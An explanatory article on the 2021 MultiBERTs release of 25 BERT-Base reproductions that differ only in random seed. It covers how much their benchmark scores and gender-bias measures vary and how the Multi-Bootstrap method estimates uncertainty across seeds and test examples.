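# The MultiBERTs: 25 Reproductions of BERT for Testing Whether Findings Hold Across Random Seeds

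## Why were 25 copies of BERT trained, and what was released?

The MultiBERTs are 25 language models that researchers at Google trained on the same text, with the same design and settings, and released in 2021. Each is a reproduction of BERT, a model that Google published in 2018 and that soon became a standard object of study in natural language processing. The only deliberate difference between them is the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator and so determines the chance elements of training. Thibault Sellam and eleven co-authors described the models in *The MultiBERTs*, a paper posted in June 2021 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. They released the models so that other researchers could check whether a finding about BERT held for BERT in general or only for the one copy they had downloaded.

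### BERT, and where chance enters its training

Training a BERT model takes two stages. The first, pre-training, uses text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The training program hides about 15% of the words, and the model predicts them from the words on either side. The program then adjusts the model's weights (about 110 million numbers in BERT-Base, the smaller of the two original sizes) to improve its predictions. At the same time, the model learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task needs human labels, so the body of text can be very large.

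Before a pre-trained model can do a particular task, a researcher must add a small output layer and train the whole model a little further on labelled examples of that task. This is called fine-tuning. Pre-training takes much more computation than fine-tuning, so most laboratories never did it. They downloaded a checkpoint, the saved weights of a model at one point in training, and fine-tuned that.

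Pre-training and fine-tuning each depend on a random seed. The pre-training seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training text. The fine-tuning seed determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the labelled examples. Someone who works from a single public checkpoint can vary only the fine-tuning seed.

Researchers then score the finished model on standard tests, and four of these matter for the MultiBERTs.

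- GLUE is a bundle of nine English language-understanding tasks.
- MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, presents two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "You outwitted me", for example, contradicts "You have never outwitted me".
- SQuAD is a reading test in which the model marks the answer to a question inside a passage.
- HANS checks whether a model trained on MNLI relies on shared words instead of sentence structure. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence occurs in the first.

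### Artifact and procedure

Sellam and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between an artifact, which is one particular trained model (a file of weights), and the procedure that produced it. The procedure consists of the architecture, the training data, the method for setting the initial weights and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Repeating the procedure with a new seed produces a different artifact.

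Papers about BERT usually make claims about the training procedure. For example, "BERT represents syntax in its middle layers" reads as a claim about what this kind of training does to this kind of network. If the evidence comes from one downloaded checkpoint, it supports the claim only for that checkpoint. Testing the checkpoint on more examples measures its behaviour more precisely but doesn't show what a second training run would have produced. One checkpoint is enough for a company that is about to put that model into a product. But a researcher who recommends a training method, or explains how a kind of model works, needs evidence from more than one run.

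In the paper's opening example, a researcher measures gender bias in a BERT checkpoint and gets a score of 0.35. An intervention on that checkpoint lowers the score to 0.25. The researcher then trains a new checkpoint with the intervention in place from the start, and it scores 0.30. These results don't show that the intervention works better as a later correction than as part of the original training, because the new checkpoint also had a new seed. Without the intervention, that seed might have given 0.40, in which case the intervention removed just as much bias as before, or 0.30, in which case it did nothing. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much the score changes when only the seed changes, and almost nobody outside a large laboratory could afford to find that out for BERT.

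### The evidence that seeds matter

The best-known evidence that random seeds matter came from an experiment on fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned Google's public BERT-Base checkpoint on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

The 100 models performed similarly on MNLI itself, with accuracy ranging from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. Of the 9,815 examples in the test, all 100 models got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. On average, any two models agreed on 93.1% of the labels.

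The models differed much more on HANS, but mainly in one of the six main categories into which McCoy and colleagues divided the test. In that category, the second sentence of each pair rearranges words from the first and does not follow from it. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%. The best-known gap is in one of the simplest cases, where the subject and object are swapped, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". One model got 0.0% of these right and another got 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher who happened to fine-tune the first model would have reported that BERT ignores word order entirely, while one who fine-tuned the second might have written that BERT had picked up some grammar.

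McCoy and colleagues thought the likely cause was that training can settle into many different solutions that fit the MNLI examples equally well, and nothing in the network's design favours the grammatical ones. Later work on the same 100 models fits that account. Juneja and colleagues (2022), as summarized in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that the models that did relatively well on the word-overlap cases and the models that failed them sit in separate basins of the loss landscape. If error is height over the space of all possible weights, the two groups lie in different valleys with a ridge between them. The models that failed had therefore reached a different solution rather than simply stopping short of the better one.

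All 100 models shared one pre-training run, however, so the experiment could not show what a different pre-training seed would do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, examined that question. Underspecification means that the same training recipe and data can often produce many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test, so chance determines which one results. The paper compared BERT models from separate pre-training runs and found large differences on stress tests, which are sets of examples written to expose a particular weakness. This showed that variation also came from pre-training, which most researchers had no means of repeating.

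### The people behind the release

Several researchers behind this earlier work went on to make the MultiBERTs. Tal Linzen had co-written the study of 100 fine-tuning runs, and D'Amour had led the one on underspecification. Sellam was the first author, and the others were Steve Yadlowsky, Jason Wei, Naomi Saphra, Jasmijn Bastings, Iulia Turc, Jacob Eisenstein, Dipanjan Das, Ian Tenney and Ellie Pavlick. According to the commit history of Google's *multiberts-seed_0-step_0k* (2021), Sellam uploaded that checkpoint to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 5 November 2021, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

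Pavlick is listed last among the authors. In this field, that position usually goes to the senior author, who guides the project. Author order is the main public evidence of her role. Her Google Research profile from around that time, *Ellie Pavlick*, lists her as an assistant professor at Brown University and a member of Google AI, with research interests in semantics and natural language inference.

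The MultiBERTs draw on three of her earlier papers, which help explain why she would have cared about the problem. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), written with McCoy and Linzen, introduced HANS. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), written with Tenney and Das, reported that BERT's layers handle linguistic tasks in a natural order: parts of speech first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then the roles that words play in an event, and finally coreference, the matching of a pronoun to the person or thing it stands for. This was a claim about BERT in general, but the evidence came from checkpoints that Google had already released. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), by Kellie Webster and colleagues, examined associations such as "surgeon" with "he" more than "she", and found that training on altered text could weaken them.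 Sellam and colleagues used that method in their main worked example.

### What the release contains

The release consists mainly of 25 final checkpoints, one for each pre-training seed. The team also saved 28 intermediate checkpoints from each of five runs, every 20,000 steps at first and every 100,000 later, so that others could study how abilities appear during training. These 140 intermediate checkpoints bring the total to 165, or about 68 gigabytes.

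The team released the models with a code library for the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of an average result when both the seeds and the test examples are samples. They also published the models' predictions on individual GLUE examples, so researchers can study where the models disagree on those tasks without fine-tuning them.

### The recipe and its cost

The team used Google's original BERT code and kept most of its settings. Every model has the 12-layer BERT-Base architecture and was trained on batches of 256 text sequences, with starting weights drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution as in the original BERT. The team made three changes to the original setup.

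| | Original BERT | MultiBERTs | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1 million | 2 million | After 1 million steps the new models lagged behind the original on GLUE |
| Sequence length | 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for most of training, then 512 | 512 tokens throughout | More text per step, and simpler code |
| Training text | Wikipedia and BooksCorpus | A newer copy of both, which Turc and colleagues had collected for a 2019 paper | The exact original text was no longer available |

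With these changes, each MultiBERT processed roughly six times as much text as the original BERT. Two million steps of 256 sequences, at up to 512 tokens each, come to about 262 billion tokens, counting repeats. The original schedule, which used the shorter length for nine-tenths of its steps, comes to about 43 billion.

The team did not find a single setting that matched the original BERT on every benchmark. Models trained for one million steps matched it on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE. After two million steps, they matched it on GLUE and scored clearly higher on SQuAD. The team released the longer-trained models because it considered stronger models more interesting to study. Google's model card, *MultiBERTs, Intermediate Checkpoint*, calls the set a best-effort reproduction and says that other differences from the original have probably gone unnoticed.

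The 25 models are close replicas of one another but only loose replicas of the original BERT. This does little harm to their main purpose. Comparing them with one another isolates the effect of the seed, because nothing else was deliberately varied. A difference between the 25 and the original checkpoint is harder to explain, because the seed, the training text and the length of training all differ.

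Each pre-training run took about 4.5 days on 16 TPU v2 chips, which are processors Google designs for neural networks. This comes to 1,728 chip-hours per model and 43,200 for all 25, or nearly five years on a single chip. The total excludes fine-tuning and the additional models the team trained to study gender bias. A university group with a few processors could hardly have pre-trained BERT 25 times, although it could fine-tune BERT 100 times, as McCoy and colleagues did.

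## How much do the 25 models differ?

Most of the 25 models get similar scores on ordinary benchmarks. The models differ much more on tests such as HANS, which target a particular weakness, and on a measure of gender bias. The pre-training seed accounts for most of the variation in the bias measure but less than half of the variation in accuracy on ordinary tasks.

### Scores on ordinary benchmarks

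For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned every model on eight of the nine GLUE tasks. They tried four learning rates (settings for how far each training step moves the weights) and kept the best score. They repeated this five times per model and averaged the results. They also tested the models on two versions of SQuAD.

On most of these tests, the original BERT scored between the worst and the best of the 25 models. It scored higher than all of them on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, and lower than all of them on SQuAD.

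Chance could explain part of this. If the original were a 26th model from the same recipe, it would have about an 8% chance of coming first or last on any one test, so one such result in ten tests would not be surprising.

The training recipe had also changed, though, and that more likely explains the gap on SQuAD. Models trained for one million steps matched the original, and the gap appeared only during the second million. Longer training doesn't obviously explain the QQP result, because the original did better with less training. A single original checkpoint is too little evidence to tell whether that difference came from a lucky seed or from other changes in the recipe.

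### Agreement on individual examples

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If each gets 84% of MNLI right and they never err on the same example, they disagree on 32% of the examples. Sellam and colleagues therefore measured per-example agreement, the share of test examples on which two models give the same answer. They measured it for pairs that differed only in fine-tuning and for pairs that also differed in pre-training seed.

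| Test | What the model judges | Agreement, same pre-training seed | Agreement, different pre-training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all examples | Whether one sentence implies another | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails | The same | 88.3% | 81.9% |
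| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are (correlation between the two models' ratings) | 97.6% | 96.2% |

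On most GLUE tasks, changing the pre-training seed lowers agreement by only one or two percentage points. The drop is 3.5 points on MNLI and 6.4 points on the HANS examples where the shortcut fails. These figures support a guess by McCoy and colleagues, who had varied only fine-tuning, that repeating pre-training might make the models even more variable.

Fine-tuning alone produces most of the disagreement between models. Two MNLI models disagree on 6.4% of examples when they share a pre-training seed and on 9.9% when they have different ones, so fine-tuning accounts for about two-thirds of the disagreement. On RTE, it accounts for about 95%.

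### Why similar scores can hide different generalization

In MNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, the first tends to imply the second, so a model that only compares words can score about as well as one that uses grammar. Accuracy on the HANS sentence pairs that distinguish these two kinds of model varied by nearly 20 percentage points across the pre-training seeds.

In a 2020 study of underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues had already found that a BERT model's accuracy on MNLI was almost no guide to its accuracy on HANS. They pre-trained BERT-Large, the bigger of the two original sizes, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main MNLI test, and the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07.

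D'Amour and colleagues also tested the models on examples with spelling errors, added negations and irrelevant phrases. A model's HANS score was a poor guide to its score on any of these tests, so researchers can't assume that a seed that does well on HANS will do well elsewhere.

### Measuring gender bias with Winogender

The MultiBERTs paper measures seed variation in most detail for gender bias. It uses Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). Each sentence contains a person identified by occupation, a second person and a pronoun, and the model must decide which person the pronoun refers to.

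One sentence begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger". It continues either "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, or "even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Other versions use "he" or "they", but the pronoun's gender never changes the right answer. When Rudinger and colleagues showed each sentence to ten paid annotators, the majority chose the intended answer for 718 of the 720 sentences.

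The test covers 60 occupations. For each one, researchers take the percentage of female pronouns that the model links to the occupation and subtract the percentage of male ones. A score of 100 means the model always links "she" to the occupation and never "he", and −100 means the reverse. The bias correlation, written *r*, is the correlation between these 60 scores and the percentage of women in each occupation according to US employment statistics. An *r* near 0 means the scores don't follow the employment percentages. A high *r* means the model tends to link "she" more readily to occupations with more women, such as nursing, than to those with fewer, such as carpentry.

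The measure has several weaknesses:

- It captures how closely the preferences follow employment figures but not how strong they are. A model with slight, consistent preferences can score higher than one with strong, erratic ones.
- A high score is good evidence of bias, but a low score doesn't show that a model is unbiased, as Rudinger and colleagues themselves warned.
- The analysis treats different grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent. *WinoPron* (2024), a later revision of the test, found that models have more trouble with object forms such as "him". Some apparent bias may therefore be plain difficulty with the task.

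The test is the same for all 25 models, so these weaknesses can't by themselves cause scores to differ between seeds. They do mean that the differences may not reflect bias alone.

### The spread across seeds

Sellam and colleagues based their coreference system on a set-up from the 2020 study of gendered correlations by Webster and colleagues. They kept each BERT model's weights fixed and trained a small two-layer network on top to decide whether a pronoun and a noun phrase refer to the same person. The training examples came from OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which human annotators have marked such links. They trained five of these classifiers for each of the 25 BERT models, varying the starting weights and the order of examples, for 125 in all.

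Accuracy on the Winogender sentences hardly varied, at 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Webster and colleagues had measured 0.43 for Google's original BERT-Base checkpoint, near the middle of that range. With a different seed, that checkpoint might have shown almost no occupational stereotyping, or much more than it did.

Some of this spread could have come from the small classifiers. To check, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each pre-training seed, and the 25 averages came to 0.45 ± 0.11. They then repeatedly averaged five scores drawn at random from the whole pool, which gave 0.45 ± 0.05. The two spreads would be about equal if the pre-training seed made no difference, but the spread across seeds was about twice as wide.

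By a rough calculation, the pre-training seed accounts for about two-thirds of the variance or more, even allowing for rounding in the published figures. Averaging five unrelated scores divides their spread by √5, or about 2.2, so a spread of 0.05 among random averages implies a spread of about 0.11 among single scores. The averages within each seed also had a spread of 0.11, so averaging over classifiers removed very little of the spread.

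Sellam and colleagues also retested five of the seeds with 25 classifiers each. Four of them looked more alike than before, but seed 1 still differed from the rest. Its average bias correlation was 0.571, against 0.368 for seed 0. The difference of 0.203 had a p-value of 0.009, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the two seeds were the same. That p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because five seeds make ten possible pairs and the researchers tested one that already looked different. The comparison across all 25 seeds is stronger evidence.

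This much variation also makes it hard to compare kinds of model using one checkpoint of each. Webster and colleagues reported bias correlations of 0.28 and 0.50 for the Base and Large versions of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, although the two were equally accurate at coreference. They had retrained the classifier five times but had only one checkpoint of each version. If ALBERT varies with its seed as much as BERT-Base does, the correlations for two checkpoints of the same version would differ by at least 0.22 about one time in six.

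### Variation in ordinary accuracy

Fine-tuning matters more for accuracy on GLUE. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) analysed the predictions Google published for the 25 models on three tasks.

| Task | Test examples | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy across 25 runs | Examples that all 25 runs got right | Intraclass correlation for the pre-training seed |
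|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 | 84.3% | 0.002 (0.2 points) | 64% | 0.38 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 92.0% | 0.005 (0.5 points) | 82% | 0.38 |
| RTE | 277 | 62.8% | 0.061 (6.1 points) | Under 1% | 0.13 |

For the same 25 pre-trained models, the standard deviation of the scores is about 30 times as large on RTE as on MNLI, mainly because fine-tuning on RTE is unstable. The small RTE test set matters less, since a fresh sample of 277 examples would typically move one model's score by about 3 points, half the spread that Knopov and Shvai found.

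The intraclass correlation comes from a larger set of 125 runs, with five fine-tuning seeds for each pre-training seed. It measures the share of the variance between pre-training seeds. It would be 1 if all five fine-tunings of a given model scored the same, and 0 if they were no more alike than fine-tunings of different models. On MNLI and SST-2, the pre-training seed explains 38% of the variance and fine-tuning explains the other 62%. On RTE, the shares are 13% and 87%, and the 13% is barely distinguishable from zero.

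The standard deviations in the table don't isolate the effect of pre-training, even though all the runs used the same fine-tuning seed. Knopov and Shvai found that fixing the fine-tuning seed left the variance within 20% of its value when both the pre-training and fine-tuning seeds varied. This is probably because a given order of examples can suit one pre-trained model and not another, so using the same order for all 25 doesn't affect them equally.

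### Why the two results are compatible

The pre-training seed thus explains roughly two-thirds or more of the variance in the Winogender bias correlation, but well under half of the variance in GLUE accuracy. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in two ways.

How much the models differ depends partly on what is measured. Fine-tuning on MNLI directly rewards accuracy on MNLI, which pulls different pre-trained models towards similar scores. Coreference training doesn't directly reward a particular bias correlation, so differences left over from pre-training can persist.

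The other is that the encoder was frozen in the Winogender experiment, so the classifier could only use associations BERT already contained. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of BERT's weights, so the fine-tuning seed can affect the result far more.

The BERT-Large experiment offers some evidence that freezing the encoder matters. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned models to rate how similar two sentences are. They then tested whether the models rated "a nurse is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and how strongly such differences correlated with employment statistics. This bias measure is much like the Winogender one, but the encoder was not frozen. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the published variance ratio converts to an intraclass correlation of about 0.3, which is close to the GLUE accuracy figures and far below the frozen Winogender result.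 This estimate is loose because it comes from only five pre-training runs of a larger model. A much better test would be to fine-tune all 25 MultiBERTs on coreference without freezing them and divide up the variance in the same way.

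## How does the Multi-Bootstrap test whether a result holds across seeds?

An average score over 25 models is uncertain because another 25 seeds would produce different models, and another set of test examples would give the same models different scores. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues present in *The MultiBERTs*, estimates both kinds of uncertainty together. It repeatedly draws random samples from the results the researcher already has. How much the average varies across these samples approximates how much it would vary with new seeds and new examples.

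### What the method estimates

For a pre-training seed *s*, let L(*s*) be the average score its model would get on an unlimited supply of test examples. The target, θ, is the average of L(*s*) over all the seeds the pre-training procedure could have used, so it describes the procedure rather than a single model.

Nobody can measure θ directly, because a real experiment has a limited number of seeds (nₛ) and test examples (nₓ). The results form a table with one row per seed and one column per example. If the score is accuracy, each cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimate, θ̂, is the average of all the cells, and the Multi-Bootstrap estimates how far θ̂ is likely to be from θ.

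### The procedure, step by step

1. Draw nₛ seeds at random from the nₛ available, with replacement, so that some seeds can appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw nₓ test examples from the test set in the same way.
3. Score every drawn seed on the same drawn examples.
4. Average the scores to get one bootstrap estimate.
5. Repeat many times (1,000 in the paper's experiments).

These steps follow the code in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text has an index error that gives the drawn test set as many examples as there are seeds.

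A small case shows the arithmetic. Three seeds answer four test items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seed B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seed C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the 12 answers are right, so θ̂ is 7/12, or about 0.58. Suppose the first draw gives seeds A, A and C and items 1, 2, 2 and 4. Each drawn seed gets three of the four items right, so the bootstrap estimate is 0.75. If the next draw gives seeds B, B and C and items 2, 3, 4 and 4, each drawn seed gets one item right and the estimate is 0.25. Much of the gap comes from the items, because the second draw leaves out item 1, which every seed gets right, and twice includes item 4, which every seed gets wrong.

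To compare two kinds of model, the researcher computes both averages in each repetition and records the difference. The p-value for an improvement is the share of repetitions in which the difference is negative. This works because the bootstrap differences centre on the observed difference. If their spread matches the real error and is roughly symmetric, the share below zero is about the chance of seeing an improvement at least as large as the observed one when the true improvement is zero.

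When an experiment fine-tunes each pre-trained model several times, the Multi-Bootstrap averages over all the fine-tuning runs for each pre-training seed it draws, rather than resampling them. Any fine-tuning noise left in those averages adds to the spread between seeds.

### Why seeds and examples need separate draws

An ordinary bootstrap treats every measurement as an independent draw, but the cells of this table are not independent. One model produces all the answers in a row, so an unlucky seed can lower scores across the whole row, and a hard example can do the same to its column. Testing 25 models on the 9,815 MNLI examples produces 245,375 answers, but from only 25 seeds.

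The paper's Theorem 1 shows that separate draws deal with this when there are enough seeds and examples. As both numbers grow in a fixed proportion, the error in θ̂ approaches a bell curve centred on zero, and the bootstrap errors approach the same curve. The variance of θ̂ is then roughly

Vₓ/nₓ + Vₛ/nₛ

where Vₓ measures how much examples differ in difficulty, averaged over seeds, and Vₛ measures how much L(*s*) differs between seeds. More test examples shrink only the first term, so they cannot remove uncertainty about seeds.

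The two terms can be very different in size. For 25 runs on RTE, Knopov and Shvai's published variances imply a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from the 277 examples and 1.1 points from the runs. A huge test set would remove only the error from the examples. On MNLI, the examples contribute about 0.3 points and the runs less than 0.05, so extra seeds would barely reduce the uncertainty in average accuracy.

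The theorem covers only scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method also works for other common measures, including the BLEU score for translation. Their main example depends on the method working beyond averages, because it uses a bias correlation, which is not an average over examples. They also could not prove how fast the approximation improves, so researchers can't use the theorem to work out how many seeds are enough.

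### Earlier work on rows and columns

Statisticians studied this kind of resampling long before the MultiBERTs. McCullagh's *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000) analysed a scheme that resamples the rows and columns of a table independently, as the Multi-Bootstrap does. Owen named the scheme in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) and extended the analysis to tables with many missing entries, such as Netflix ratings, where each customer has rated only a few films. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extended this work to more than two crossed factors.

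*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch, 2018) had already proved that the pigeonhole bootstrap works in large samples for averages and for many more complicated statistics. Sellam and colleagues call their procedure new and cite none of these four papers. Their contribution is better described as applying a known resampling scheme to training seeds, with designs and code suited to language models.

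By Owen's formula, resampling the 245,375 MNLI answers individually, instead of drawing seeds and examples separately, would understate the variance due to seeds by a factor of about 10,000.

Separate draws are not exact either. McCullagh proved that no resampling scheme of this general type gives the right variance in every case, and calculated two errors in this one:

- **Too little variance from seeds.** The bootstrap multiplies the seed term by (nₛ − 1)/nₛ. This removes 4% of it with 25 seeds, 20% with five and half with two.
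- **Too much variance from interactions.** An interaction here means that a particular model does unusually well or badly on a particular example. The bootstrap counts this part of the variance about three times.

With 25 seeds and thousands of examples, both errors are usually small. They matter more when there are few seeds or when interactions make up much of the total.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

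Sellam and colleagues describe three designs for comparing models, which differ in how the two sides of the comparison are related. The simplest compares a set of models trained from different seeds with a single fixed number, such as human accuracy or the score of one published checkpoint. The Multi-Bootstrap then measures uncertainty only for the set of models.

The paper uses this design to compare the MultiBERTs with the original BERT checkpoint on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The MultiBERTs score 1.9 to 2.9 points higher (95% confidence interval, p < 0.001).

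The test doesn't establish the paper's hypothesis that the MultiBERTs procedure outperforms the original BERT procedure, because it treats the original checkpoint's score as fixed, even though a different seed would have changed it. If the two procedures were equally good, the original checkpoint would still score lowest of the 26 about 4% of the time, so the evidence for a better procedure is much weaker than p < 0.001 suggests.

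### A paired test of an intervention

In a paired design, each changed model starts from the same pre-trained checkpoint as its baseline. The Multi-Bootstrap draws the same seeds and examples for the baseline and changed models. If a seed scores unusually high both before and after the change, the excess largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The main example is a test of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which means training on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on such text from the earlier study by Webster and colleagues. They then measured the bias correlation on Winogender again, resampling its 60 occupations as the test examples.

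The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). (The 0.423 is slightly below the plain average of 0.45, probably because the published values are averages over bootstrap samples.) Accuracy did not change significantly, going from 62.6% to 62.3% (p = 0.210).

Pairing helps here because the two groups' correlations overlap, ranging from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. A researcher who compared an untreated model with a treated model from another seed could have concluded that CDA increased bias. Within pairs, the correlation fell for most seeds.

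The comparison has no control group that trained for 50,000 extra steps on ordinary text, so the result reflects the combined effect of the extra training and the swapped pronouns. But the extra steps add only 2.5% to the length of pre-training, and there is no apparent reason to expect that a little more ordinary text would lower the correlation this much.

### An unpaired test of two training procedures

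Sellam and colleagues also asked whether using CDA from the start works better than adding it at the end. They trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, for two million steps each. The design is unpaired because these models don't share checkpoints with the models that received CDA at the end. The Multi-Bootstrap therefore draws seeds separately for each group but uses the same test examples for both.

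This design assumes that the seed errors of the two groups are unrelated. If they are positively correlated, the method overstates the uncertainty, which is the safer mistake. A negative correlation would make it understate the uncertainty, but the paper argues there is little reason to expect one.

The models trained with CDA from the start had an average bias correlation of 0.192, against 0.256 for those that received it late. The difference was not significant. The p-value depended heavily on what the researchers resampled:

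| What the bootstrap resamples | Difference in bias correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Each of the smaller p-values comes from a narrower test. Resampling only seeds tests whether new models would show the same difference on these 60 occupations, while resampling only occupations tests whether these models would show it on other occupations. Knopov and Shvai argue that benchmark comparisons usually concern performance on that benchmark, in which case holding the test set fixed is reasonable. But a claim about gender bias normally covers more than 60 job titles, so the combined test is the right one here.

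The combined p-value may be somewhat too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the two narrower tests imply standard errors of about 0.027 and 0.041, which combine to 0.050, while the combined test implies 0.057. Triple-counted interactions would produce this kind of extra variance. Correcting for it would lower the p-value to roughly 0.06 to 0.10, so the result would still be inconclusive.

The models also differed in the number of hidden words per sequence during training, which was 20 for the from-scratch models and up to 80 for the MultiBERTs. Even a significant result would therefore not have isolated the effect of using CDA from the start.

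### How few seeds are too few?

The theorem applies when there are many seeds, but Sellam and colleagues also used the method with five. They compared models after one million and two million training steps, and only five runs had saved checkpoints at one million.

| Task | Accuracy after 1 million steps | Accuracy after 2 million steps | p-value for an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 84.4% | < 0.001 |
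| RTE | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.141 |
| MRPC | 86.1% | 86.0% | 0.564 |

Five seeds are a small sample for the bootstrap. If all five improve, every redraw of them also shows an improvement. Yet if extra training made no difference and each seed were equally likely to go up or down, all five would still go up one time in 32, or about 3%. A p-value below 0.001 therefore depends on assumptions about how the seeds vary.

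Knopov and Shvai tested a similar two-level bootstrap in simulations where they knew the true difference between two training methods. They resampled runs separately for each method and test items jointly for both, as in the unpaired Multi-Bootstrap, and counted how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained that difference.

With two runs per method and large differences between seeds, the interval contained the true value only 84% of the time. This fell to 73% when the runs' scores on individual items were very closely correlated. With five to eight runs, coverage generally rose to 94% or 95%, but in the closely correlated case it was only 90% at five runs. When seeds mattered little, the intervals were too wide and contained the true value 98% to 100% of the time.

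The failure with two runs is easiest to see when item noise is negligible. The interval then stretches from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one method and a run of the other, so it includes zero only if the two pairs of scores overlap. If the methods are identical, there are six equally likely ways to order the four scores by method. In two of these, both runs of one method beat both runs of the other, and the interval excludes the true difference of zero, so coverage in this case is two-thirds.

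Intervals that ignored seeds and resampled only test items did far worse. When seed differences were large, they contained the true value about 53% of the time, and more runs did not help. Knopov and Shvai recommend a Welch interval, a standard method based on the *t* distribution, for three runs or fewer. Davezies and colleagues were more optimistic about small samples, since the pigeonhole bootstrap worked well in their simulations with as few as five groups in each dimension.

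The MNLI result probably holds despite these doubts. Knopov and Shvai re-examined the same five pairs with a *t*-based method, which allows for the small number of seeds. They estimated a gain of 0.94 points, with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 1.14. All five seeds must have improved for the interval to be that narrow.

### A non-significant difference does not show equality

A test can fail to find a difference because none exists or because the experiment was too small to detect one. So the p-value of 0.564 on MRPC doesn't show that one and two million steps work equally well, and the p-value of 0.210 doesn't show that CDA leaves accuracy unchanged.

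Showing practical equality requires an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then usually runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to rule out a difference larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

Knopov and Shvai applied this test to the five models with checkpoints at one and two million steps:

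| Task | Gain from the second million steps (points) | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.94 | 0.73 to 1.14 | Not shown | Yes |
| SST-2 | 1.01 | 0.65 to 1.37 | Not shown | Yes |
| RTE | −4.04 | −9.43 to 1.34 | Not shown | Not shown |

Training for a second million steps improved scores on MNLI and SST-2 by less than two points. On RTE, five pairs of models were too few to show whether the extra training helped.

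These estimates differ from those in *The MultiBERTs* partly because the fine-tuning differed. Knopov and Shvai used one fine-tuning seed and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ throughout. Sellam and colleagues used several fine-tuning seeds and chose the best learning rate for each group of models, which was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for those pre-trained for one million steps. Fixing the lower rate probably disadvantaged these shorter-trained models and so enlarged the gain on MNLI. On RTE, the estimated effect reversed direction, which fits the instability of fine-tuning on that task.

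A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. Across all 25 models, Knopov and Shvai found that the lower of two learning rates improved MNLI accuracy by 0.40 points, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero but lies well within a one-point margin.

Equivalence tests can require many training runs. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when two methods are identical, each method needs roughly 17 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ margin)² runs, with a recommended minimum of five. A one-point margin requires about five runs per method on SST-2 but 636 on RTE. Even a five-point margin on RTE requires 27, two more than the 25 MultiBERTs.

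## What have researchers learned from these models and later multi-seed sets?

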